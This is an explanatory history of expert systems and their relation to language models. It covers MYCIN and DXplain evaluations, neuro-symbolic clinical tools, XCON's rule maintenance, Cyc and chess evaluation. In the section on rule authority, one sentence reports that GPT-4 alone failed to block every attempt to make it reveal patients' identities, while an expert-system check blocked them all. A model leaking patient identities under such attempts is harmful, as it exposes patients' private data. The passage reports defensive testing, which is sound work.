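An earlier evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid the source of each recommendation in their meningitis study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on meningitis then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

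| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
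| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but the best faculty specialist was only two ratings behind, and ten cases are too few to show which was better. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant as a group, but that result includes the student's low score and doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Disagreements among the expert raters also lowered every score. In one case, four raters would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

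The details support the argument that written rules help with rare cases. Five of the seven treatments that missed a treatable cause were for a patient with tuberculous meningitis. Under MYCIN's rules, a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission counted as a clue to that disease, and a program applies such a rule every time. MYCIN's knowledge base also included a drug combination that had then appeared only in recent specialist journals. MYCIN also recommended drugs more sparingly than the ward doctors did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one or none would have been enough.

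The study is good evidence that a system built on encoded expert knowledge can match specialists on written cases. It did not test a system that learned from data, so it could not show that encoding the knowledge was necessary.

### Why hospitals did not use MYCIN

MYCIN, which Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described as operating in a research setting, never entered routine care. It ran on a large shared computer at a time when doctors did not have their own. It had no connection to patients' records, so someone had to type in the history and laboratory results by answering a long series of questions. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient, and Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal implications and acceptance by doctors as open questions. Someone also had to keep editing the rules as new drugs and side effects came to light. By the late 1980s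 the expert-system industry was in decline.

### INTERNIST and DXplain

MYCIN covered only two kinds of infection. In the early 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began developing INTERNIST at the University of Pittsburgh to try to cover all of internal medicine. It had profiles of several hundred diseases. Each finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. The program credited a disease for the findings it explained and penalized it for expected findings that were absent. In 1982 its developers tested it on 19 published hospital cases with a total of 43 diagnoses. With its broad knowledge base, INTERNIST missed 18, nearly matching the hospital's doctors, who missed 15, but the experts who had discussed the cases in print missed only 8.

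DXplain also relies on disease profiles and is still in use. Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group whose researchers maintain it, dates it to 1984. Its knowledge base now has more than 2,680 diseases, more than 6,100 findings and hundreds of thousands of data points connecting them. Doctors enter findings from a fixed vocabulary, and the program returns a ranked list of diagnoses.

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The cases were more than 20 years old but apparently unpublished, so the language models had probably not seen them in training. Each system listed 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood.

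| System | Correct diagnosis in its 25, without laboratory results | Correct diagnosis in its 25, with laboratory results | Correct diagnosis in its first 5, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

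DXplain did better than the language models in every comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant. It also had more human help. The language models received each case as text. For DXplain, three physicians read each case and marked the findings. Two of the researchers then translated the findings marked by at least two physicians into the program's vocabulary. The researchers work at the laboratory that develops DXplain.

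The choice of prompt may matter as much as the choice of system. Another researcher gave the same 36 cases to ChatGPT-4, and its first six guesses included the correct diagnosis 61 percent of the time. In Feldman and colleagues' own test, the model's first five guesses included it only 36 percent of the time. They regard the 61 percent as consistent with their result of 64 percent, but that result allowed the model 25 guesses.

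Even so, two general-purpose models from early 2024, without a hand-built medical knowledge base, came close to DXplain, the product of four decades of encoding. This is strong evidence that encoding isn't necessary for that level of performance. Experts did contribute indirectly through the medical texts in the models' training data, and AI companies now also pay physicians to write criteria for grading the models' answers. The systems also made different mistakes. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 12 cases that ChatGPT-4 missed in every version of the test, and each language model found 4 of the 9 that DXplain missed. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose combining them. Their preliminary work suggests that a language model can extract the findings from a patient's notes and enter them into DXplain, which would remove much of the typing that made MYCIN impractical.

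### Language models and physicians

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that earlier research often found that newer language models diagnose as well as physicians, and sometimes better. These results also weaken the case that symbolic methods are necessary, at least for diagnosing cases that someone has already written up.

A study from Mass General Brigham was less favorable. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026), the researchers tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases in 2025. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored every stage against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. The models often did badly at differential diagnosis, the task of listing the diseases that could explain the findings so far. Science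 Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning was still limited in initial diagnosis and that a medical professional should supervise them.

The two sets of results are compatible because naming a disease once all the evidence is available is a different task from keeping the right possibilities open when little is known. Feldman and colleagues also did not grade the quality of the whole list. A score against a manual does not show how doctors would have done at the same stage. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study probably understates what current models can do.

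### Matching patients to cancer trials

Clinical trials suit explicit rules because every trial already has a written list of eligibility criteria, such as a particular mutation or no previous chemotherapy. Finding the relevant facts in hundreds of pages of patient notes is harder. Language models can both find the facts and apply the criteria, but the results are mixed. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (2025), ChatGPT-4.0 screened 124 breast cancer registrations and was good at excluding unsuitable patients, but the share of suitable patients it found ranged from none to all, depending on the trial. TrialGPT, a more specialized system built on a language model, judged individual criteria with 87.3 percent accuracy, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026). If a trial had ten criteria and the errors were independent,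 a system with that accuracy would get all ten right for only about a quarter of patients.

In *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, Kern tests a hybrid of a rule engine and a language model on synthetic cases. The rule engine classifies each patient as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous, and emails the ambiguous cases to the investigator. The language model then extracts the missing facts from the reply. The engine applies the criteria the same way every time, but it can't correct a fact that the language model misread.

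The best test of a neuro-symbolic system in this area is a randomized study by Parikh, Kolla and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency*, which used the charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Research staff who had the system's help were right about 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for staff working alone. Each chart took about 37 minutes with or without help. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, the system alone was less accurate than the staff. Mendel, the company that makes the system, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

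The average combines very different results for individual criteria. Parikh wrote that help from the system raised accuracy on tumor biomarkers from 81 to 91 percent but lowered it on performance status, a measure of how well a patient copes with daily life. Staff tended to follow the system when it was badly wrong. The trial shows that the system can help people, but no group used the same language model without the symbolic part, so the trial can't show what the encoded knowledge contributed.

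The same gap affects a 2026 study of prescreening for a national phase III trial in prostate cancer. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neurosymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) reports that a neuro-symbolic model improved the workflow and the diversity of patients considered eligible, but its written summary gives no figures. BiotechHunter's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*, a registry entry that very probably describes the same study, explains the method. Mendel's platform extracts the eligibility criteria from the records of 300 patients and ranks the patients by how many they meet, and staff review the list from the top. Syfrah's copy of the entry lists historical controls as the comparison, meaning patients whom staff screened earlier without the system. Changes in staff, patients or record-keeping since then could account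 for part of any improvement.

A larger study followed 3,804 cancer patients over 12 months. OncoDaily's *Neuro-Symbolic AI Enhances Clinical Trial Matching Across 3,800+ Cancer Patients* reports that a neuro-symbolic platform scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed patients and false matches. Standard language models scored lower, and screening time fell from about 120 minutes to 30. This is more direct evidence of an accuracy gain, although the platform differs from a standard model in more than its rules. A commentary in CancerNetwork notes that the study did not measure enrollment. Better matching may not increase enrollment. Kern cites a randomized trial with 20,707 patients in which a high-performing model had no effect on it.

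### How much authority the rules should have

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, reviewed 21 medical systems that combine a language model with explicit rules or structured knowledge. They sorted them by how much control the symbolic part has over the answer. The percentages are median improvements over whatever baseline each study chose:

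- The language model extracts facts, and a symbolic program processes them afterwards (9 percent).
- Rules or standard terms guide what the model writes (16 percent).
- The model receives facts from a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical concepts, before it answers (26 percent).
- A symbolic program checks the answer and can reject it, so that the model has to try again or abstain (40 percent).

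Gorenshtein and colleagues infer that rules work best when they can veto an answer. The evidence for this ranking is weak. Only 14 of the 21 studies reported a numerical comparison, they covered different tasks, and the results of the top two groups overlap widely. The reviewers rated all 21 at high risk of bias. Some of the baselines were also old. The most accurate system, which used a logic program to check diagnoses of sleep disorders, reached 99.5 percent accuracy, but its baseline was GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, which scored 82.6 percent. A current model might make far fewer errors for the rules to correct.

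In a comparison closer to an ablation, a system that retrieved information from a graph reached 81.2 percent accuracy when the graph drew on UMLS, a large hand-built collection of medical terms and their relations. A similar system without UMLS reached 69.2 percent. Some evidence also suggests that encoding knowledge saves computation. A model with 8 billion parameters and a knowledge graph outperformed Meditron, a medical model with 70 billion parameters. But Meditron dates from 2023, and newer small models outperform it even without a graph.

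Written medical knowledge can therefore still improve accuracy, though probably by less as language models get better. The case for using it as a check is stronger. When DXplain ranked a case of aortic dissection too low, Feldman and colleagues traced the error to one entry, which counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. Somebody can correct that entry without retraining anything. A language model can also explain its diagnosis, which may help a doctor judge it, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An expert system that can veto a language model's output can also enforce a limit that a prompt cannot guarantee. In one of the reviewed studies, an expert system blocked every attempt to make a language model reveal patients' identities, while GPT-4 alone failed to block them all.

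This kind of checking can be slow and expensive. Systems that could reject answers took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, and one study reported a hundredfold increase in cost. Only 12 of the 21 studies described an explicit way to audit the system's decisions. Writing the rules also takes work. The team behind the privacy test needed 18 months of expert effort to encode the standard cancer staging system, which medical bodies revise every few years.

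## XCON and Cyc: the cost of maintaining and completing a hand-written knowledge base

XCON, the best-known commercial expert system, consisted of rules such as which circuit board fits in which cabinet. Its owner, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had to keep rewriting these rules because they went out of date when the hardware changed, whereas a rule about tuberculous meningitis can stay correct for decades. Cyc, a project to write down common sense, contained facts that rarely go out of date, but its builders could not say how many more they needed.

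### From a customer's order to a working machine

DEC let buyers of its VAX-11/780 computer choose from a long list of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Orders often left out a necessary part or combined incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem with a rule-based program called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

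In *R1*, McDermott (1980) divided the knowledge needed to configure a VAX into two kinds. The first was facts about the components. DEC supported about 420 of them for the VAX, and a configurer had to know roughly eight properties of each, or more than 3,300 facts. The second was constraints on how components could go together, many of which nobody had written down. For example, a box had room for five small backplanes, the boards with slots that hold circuit modules. A large backplane could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those drew power from different regulators.

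### Match, select and act

McDermott wrote the program in OPS4, a rule language, and his group rewrote it in a newer version, OPS5, in 1980. Both versions keep a description of the current situation in a working memory, which for XCON held the parts on the order and the configuration so far. The interpreter, which is the inference engine, then repeats a cycle:

1. Match: it finds every rule whose conditions fit the contents of working memory.
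2. Select: it picks one of those rules. If one rule matches everything that another does and more besides, the interpreter prefers the more specific rule.
3. Act: it carries out the rule's actions, which change working memory, so different rules may match on the next cycle.

McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, a 1981 history of the project, printed an English translation of one rule. It concerns the Unibus, a shared connection for peripheral devices, and applies when all of the following are true:

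- The current subtask is putting Unibus modules into backplanes.
- The program has chosen the next module to place.
- That module is a multiplexer, which connects a group of terminals to the computer.
- The multiplexer has no panel space yet.
- The program knows what type of backplane slot the module needs, and how many.
- A backplane of that type has enough free slots.
- The program knows the electrical load already on that backplane.
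- It also knows the backplane's position in the box.

The rule's only action is to start a new subtask, checking for panel space.

Suppose the multiplexer needs two slots and a suitable backplane has five free. Both the multiplexer rule and a general rule for placing any module that fits would match. The interpreter selects the multiplexer rule because it matches the same facts plus the one about panel space, so the module stays out of the backplane for now. On the next cycle, the rules about panel space apply. If the cabinet has too little panel space, other rules determine whether to place a different module first or move the remaining modules to another cabinet. If the order has no spare cabinet, these rules add one.

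A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. McDermott had expected the program to propose arrangements, test them and undo the bad ones. But if the rules contained enough knowledge to choose the right part at each step, the program never had to undo anything. The experts' knowledge replaced almost all of the search, so XCON is a good example of how encoding expert knowledge can save computation.

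### Checking XCON's record

The usual summary of XCON's success is that it had about 2,500 rules, had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The rule count is older than the other figures. *R1 And Beyond*, an article by DEC engineer Polit based on a 1983 talk, gave 2,500 as the current total, and XCON had more than twice as many rules by 1987.

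McDermott's own account ends in early 1981 and describes a much less accurate program. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on DEC's 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 76 percent of the orders were entirely correct, close to the 75 percent that McDermott had promised DEC. Ten of the mistakes were in details that human configurers did not work out at all. If those are not counted, at least 96 percent of the orders were correct, which is within the range given in the usual summary.

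From May to December 1980, by which time DEC had expected at least 90 percent of orders to be right, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. DEC sorted the causes into five groups of roughly equal size. Three were faults in XCON's knowledge: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules and missing rules. The other two were data-entry errors and complaints about configurations that were correct. If each report concerned a different order, XCON's knowledge was at fault in about 24 percent of orders. XCON plausibly reached 95 percent accuracy or more by 1986, but through five more years of corrections rather than through its original rules.

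The savings are harder to establish. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland report that DEC estimated them at about 40 million dollars a year and that the system cost "many millions" to develop. Both estimates of the savings are large, but they depend on what wrong orders would have cost without XCON, which DEC could only estimate.

XCON's success is strong evidence that a program built on encoded knowledge can do expert work in a factory. It doesn't show that the encoding was necessary, because the alternatives that failed at DEC were conventional programs, which people also wrote by hand. Nobody at DEC tried to learn configuration from past orders. A learning system would still have needed someone to supply the specifications of each new component, since no past order would have included it.

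### Rewriting half the rules every year

McDermott wrote the first version of XCON, which had 250 rules, in about three months. He guessed that this was half the rules the program needed, but it took another 500, mostly for special situations, to reach the level DEC tested.

| Date | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| Mid-1980 (after the rewrite in OPS5) | 500 |
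| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1983 | 2,500 to 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| 1989 | 10,129 |

Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a chapter of an online history of AI, takes the higher figure for 1983 from a retrospective that McDermott wrote with Judith Bachant of DEC.

Some of this growth came from new products and some from new demands. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON was designed to add the missing parts. The factories complained that this made its diagrams useless, because they built what they could from the original order while asking the customer about what was missing. McDermott's group changed the program to configure such orders twice, once with the additions and once without. Large customers then wanted their own layouts, and sales offices wanted floor plans. Each of these changes took between 50 and 100 rules.

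By 1987 the rate at which XCON's rules changed had become a serious problem. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change.

McDermott wrote in 1980 that refining and extending a program of this kind was "quite easy". A year later, he still thought that adding a rule was straightforward, but he had learned that years of additions make a knowledge base hard to understand. When his group rewrote the program in 1980, they removed about 150 rules by eliminating duplicates, finding generalizations and simplifying its strategies. Another 100 rules, which tested whether a subtask was finished, had never been necessary.

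Changes interacted because OPS prefers specific rules to general ones. When a programmer adds a specific rule, the general rule stops applying in the cases the new rule covers, even though its text hasn't changed. Any later step that relied on the general rule's result may then go wrong. XCON's developers limited this by tying each rule to a subtask, as the first condition of the multiplexer rule does, but many constraints cross subtasks. For instance, the multiplexer's position depends on panel space, which depends on how an earlier subtask assigned boxes to cabinets. Kube-Dojo's *The Second AI Winter* describes a 1988 case study by Bernd Neumann, who found that DEC's developers increasingly struggled to make rules apply in the right order. Some rules served several situations, and editing them for one could obscure what they did in the others.

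The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of 750 rules contains about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. In most pairs the two rules never affect each other, but a maintainer has to know in which pairs they do.

DEC planned a group of 12 people to support XCON in 1980: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain the rules and three to fit the program into the company's work. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the system alone. DEC later set up a training program with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built a rival system at AT&T, report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that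 Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialize.

DEC also developed a more structured rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. AT&T separated the description of its products from the program's procedure. Its knowledge base contained statements of facts such as the maximum number of circuit packs on a shelf, and the software reported contradictions between these statements, often before anyone ran the program. AT&T's engineers thought this made their system much easier to maintain. But some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and although a better language makes each change easier and safer, the number of changes still depends on the products.

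### The decline of the expert-system industry

Most expert-system projects that failed during the industry's decline in the late 1980s probably struggled before they faced maintenance costs like DEC's, either in getting the knowledge out of experts or in turning a prototype into something people used. Few companies had anything like XCON. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a first-hand recollection of the business, notes that only a few expert systems ever reached thousands of rules. DEC, which had the worst maintenance problem, kept expanding XCON while the industry shrank and used it until the early 1990s. Maintenance costs were still real, and companies that bought an expert system on the strength of a demonstration often had no budget for them.

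Two other causes had little to do with rules. The first was that many AI companies depended on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp, and ordinary workstations from Sun and Apollo became able to run the same programs for less money. In May 1988 Symbolics, a leading maker of Lisp machines, laid off 225 of its 640 employees. The second was a fall in government funding. Jack Schwartz, who ran the computing office of the US defense research agency DARPA, thought that AI was promising but that current methods would not scale up. According to Kube-Dojo, the office's spending on AI and robotics fell from about 47 million dollars in 1987 to under 31 million in 1989.

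Historians also mention inflated expectations, which made the other problems worse. McDermott worried about this in 1981. He thought many of XCON's supporters at DEC saw it as a program that could be finished and freed of errors, when they should have seen it as an expert that would keep making mistakes.

### Lenat's case for writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had worked with Feigenbaum at Stanford, thought that expert systems had a deeper flaw, which was that they failed absurdly on cases outside their specialty. His favorite example was a program for skin diseases that, given a description of a rusty car, would diagnose measles. The program contained no information that cars are not alive and cannot catch diseases. A human specialist can fall back on general knowledge in an unfamiliar case. Lenat wanted programs to be able to do the same, and in 1984 he started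 Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

Lenat thought a program could learn for itself only after people had given it basic knowledge, because people who write for other people leave out what everyone knows. A journalist who reports a man's death does not add that he will stay dead. A program needs such facts to understand the report, so it can't learn them from the report. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which Lenat and Feigenbaum published in 1991, sets out a plan in three stages. First, people would write a broad knowledge base by hand. Once it was large enough, the program would learn faster by reading than from its human editors. When it reached the limits of what people know, it would continue by doing its own research. Lenat expected the second stage to begin in the mid-1990s.

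Cyc's editors write assertions in a formal language, CycL, which is based on logic. Two simple assertions and a rule look like this:

- (isa Fido Dog): Fido is a dog.
- (genls Dog Mammal): every dog is a mammal.
- (implies (and (isa ?X ?A) (genls ?A ?B)) (isa ?X ?B)): if X is an A, and every A is a B, then X is a B.

The question marks indicate variables. If the inference engine sets ?X to Fido, ?A to Dog and ?B to Mammal, both conditions hold and it can conclude that Fido is a mammal. Most of Cyc's rules are less simple, because common sense has many exceptions. For example, birds can fly, but penguins can't, and neither can a bird in a small box.

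A single collection of such statements soon contradicts itself, so Cyc's builders divided the knowledge base into microtheories, each with its own assumptions. "Dracula is a vampire" is true in the microtheory for Bram Stoker's novel, and "there are no vampires" is true in the one for the real world. Assertions have to be consistent only within a microtheory and the more general microtheories it inherits from. The division also makes reasoning faster, because the engine can ignore microtheories irrelevant to a question. XCON's subtasks did a similar job on a smaller scale.

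### How large Cyc became

In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written assertions. In a 2006 introduction to Cyc, Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues reported more than 2.2 million assertions about some 250,000 terms. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc had about 30 million assertions after 40 years, and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and cost about 200 million dollars.

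These totals suggest that Cyc never really reached the second stage of Lenat's plan. A million assertions in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year, and 30 million in 2,000 person-years is 15,000. If Cyc had begun to learn mainly by reading, its output per person-year should have risen far more than that. The comparison is rough, since different counts may include different kinds of assertion, and a count doesn't measure how useful the assertions are.

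Lenat's premise was also too strong. Any one text leaves out what its readers already know, but language models have learned a great deal of common sense from very large numbers of texts. This is strong evidence against the claim that people have to write this knowledge down before a program can learn.

### What Cyc could do

Cyc's early demonstrations included searching for photographs by their captions. Asked for pictures of happy people, Cyc found one captioned "A man watching his daughter take her first step". A 1990s search program that matched words could not have found it, because the request and the caption have no words in common. Cyc had to work out that parents love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. But Cyc's builders chose the examples and could write any assertions those examples needed.

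Cyc did less well in tests by outsiders. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of more than 100 everyday questions and found that Cyc could not answer most of them. About ten years later, Project Halo gave three teams, one of them from Cycorp, four months to encode some 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, at a cost of about $10,000 a page. Their programs then took an exam modeled on the Advanced Placement test for American high-school students. The best scores were roughly a passing grade, and Cycorp's program scored below the other two. Those two had far less general knowledge to draw on, so Cyc's two decades of work on common-sense knowledge gave it no visible advantage in this test.

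Cyc had practical uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped medical researchers turn questions in English into precise searches of patient databases. This job was narrower than the one Lenat had in mind and closer to XCON's.

Researchers have long complained that Cycorp published too little for anyone to judge Cyc. In their 2015 review *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus knew of no systematic published evaluation of what the system contained and could do. The same year, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. The lack of evaluations makes that verdict hard to prove, but it also counts against Cyc, because the project had four decades to measure what its knowledge added to a standard task.

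### Lenat and Marcus's proposal for language models

Marcus took a more favorable view in 2023, when he and Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They list 16 capabilities that a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its reasoning and tracking the sources of its information. They argue that language models are fluent and broad but unreliable, while Cyc can show every step from its assertions to its conclusion. They suggest that Cyc could check a language model's statements and reject the false ones, or generate large numbers of true statements for training. They also suggest that the language model could propose new assertions for Cyc, which would ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

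The most convincing part of Lenat and Marcus's proposal is using Cyc to check statements, and checking is also the most convincing part of Belle and Marcus's broader case for neuro-symbolic AI. But Cyc can check a statement only if the translation into CycL is correct and the knowledge base covers the subject. If a language model does the translation, it may introduce errors before Cyc starts reasoning. If Cyc lacks the relevant assertions, it can neither confirm nor reject the statement. Lenat and Marcus offer no experiment that compares a language model with and without Cyc, so it is unknown how often these problems would occur.

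Lenat died in August 2023, shortly after finishing the paper. By 2025 Cycorp, the company he founded, was selling automation software mainly to the health care industry. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, the free version of part of the knowledge base, in 2017, and the full knowledge base remains private.

### A parts list and the everyday world

XCON's builders had advantages that Cyc's never had. DEC designed the components, so for any question about a VAX, an engineer knew the answer or had the authority to decide it. The component list also showed which descriptions were missing, and so how much work was left. In May 1979 DEC supported 420 components and the program had descriptions of fewer than 100. One engineer added the rest with about three months' effort. There was no such list of constraints, and McDermott's estimate of them was badly wrong. The experts swore they had told him everything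 relevant to two of the subtasks, but they hadn't. But when a constraint was missing, the program produced a faulty diagram, and someone in the factory reported it on a form.

Cyc's editors had no parts list or factory to check common-sense knowledge against, so they had to guess which facts a future program would need. Nobody can say whether 30 million assertions cover most of common sense or a small fraction of it, and a missing one may go unnoticed until a question requires it. DEC's maintainers, by contrast, worked from problem reports, about three-fifths of which pointed to a specific fact or rule that needed fixing.

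## Chess: how hand-written evaluation was replaced by a learned one

Unlike Cyc's builders, chess programmers can easily measure what a piece of knowledge adds by having a program play thousands of games against a copy that lacks it. Chess programs relied on hand-written knowledge for decades before learned knowledge replaced most of it, so there are good records of how much it helped at each stage.

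### Search and evaluation

A chess program chooses a move by examining its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those and so on, which together form a game tree. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. Few lines of play end within the depth a computer can search, so the program has to estimate who is winning at the point where it stops, using a formula called the evaluation function.

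To write an evaluation function by hand, a programmer picks features that strong players consider important, gives each a weight and adds up the results. In an example much simpler than any serious program's function, a pawn counts 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A side loses 0.4 points for each pawn missing from the three that normally shelter its king, and 0.25 for each isolated pawn (one with no friendly pawn on the columns next to it).

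| Feature | White | Black | White's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Queen, rook, knight, 5 pawns: 22 | Queen, rook, bishop, 6 pawns: 23 | −1.0 |
| King safety | No pawns missing: 0 | 2 pawns missing: −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Pawn structure | No isolated pawns: 0 | 2 isolated pawns: −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | +0.3 |

White is a pawn down, but the function rates White's position as slightly better. With a weight of 0.2 for missing pawns, it would rate Black's position as better.

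The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest. A method called alpha-beta pruning lets it skip most of the tree. Suppose it has found that White's first option leads to +0.3 against the best defense, and the first reply it examines to the second option wins a knight for Black, for a score of −2.7. It can ignore Black's other replies, because this one already makes the second option worse than the first. If the program always examined the best moves first, it would need to evaluate only about 2,450 of the 1.5 million positions and would still reach the same answer. Programmers therefore put a lot of chess knowledge into guessing which moves to examine first.

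*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, evaluated positions in 2016. It used a weighted sum like the one above, but with many more features, such as trapped pieces and pairs of bishops, and separate piece values for the middlegame and the endgame. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so a special search first played out any captures in progress.

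### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is Sutton's first example of computation outperforming human knowledge. The machine had 480 chips built for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, reads the same case differently, concluding that Deep Blue was a hybrid and a triumph of expert knowledge as well as of search. He points out that it evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. For example, a rook is stronger on a column with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's builders refined this rule by giving the rook about half the credit for an open column if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column. This refinement was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. The builders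 had added many of their features after experts analyzed games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost.

The builders' accounts support him. In their slides for the Hot Chips conference, they called chip speed "secondary" and set the goal of including every evaluation term from chess books. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five factors in the victory. Three concern search, and the other two are the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

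Deep Blue contained a great deal of expert knowledge, but it is less clear how much of that knowledge it needed. Neither Sutton nor Nielsen cites a test in which the machine played without it. Sutton was also comparing Deep Blue with programs meant to imitate human thinking, and compared with those, it did rely mainly on search.

Nielsen also objects that Sutton's lesson is about what works "ultimately", so it gives no guidance about the next five or ten years. Learned evaluation performed poorly in the 1990s. NeuroChess, a 1995 program, fed 175 hand-designed features into a neural network and won only 13 percent of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the method that later defeated Stockfish would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He is probably right, given how much computation that method needed.

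### How AlphaZero learned from the rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, replaces the hand-written evaluation with a neural network. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

AlphaZero also searches differently. Its Monte Carlo tree search repeats a short cycle, called a simulation:

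1. Starting from the current position, it follows a path of moves down the tree. At each step it favors moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good values so far, or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. It averages the new value into its record for every move on the path.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move and then chose a move at random, with probabilities in proportion to how often the search had tried each one. It played both sides of every game. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce the loss

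(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the value the network predicted. The sum runs over the possible moves, where π is the share of simulations that tried a move and p is the probability the network assigned to it. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and one knight move a probability of 0.1. The search tries the knight move in 400 of its 800 simulations, and the side to move wins the game. Training, which uses no human games, then raises the value towards 1 and the knight move's probability towards 0.5. The next search starts from better guesses and can find better moves, which become new training targets.

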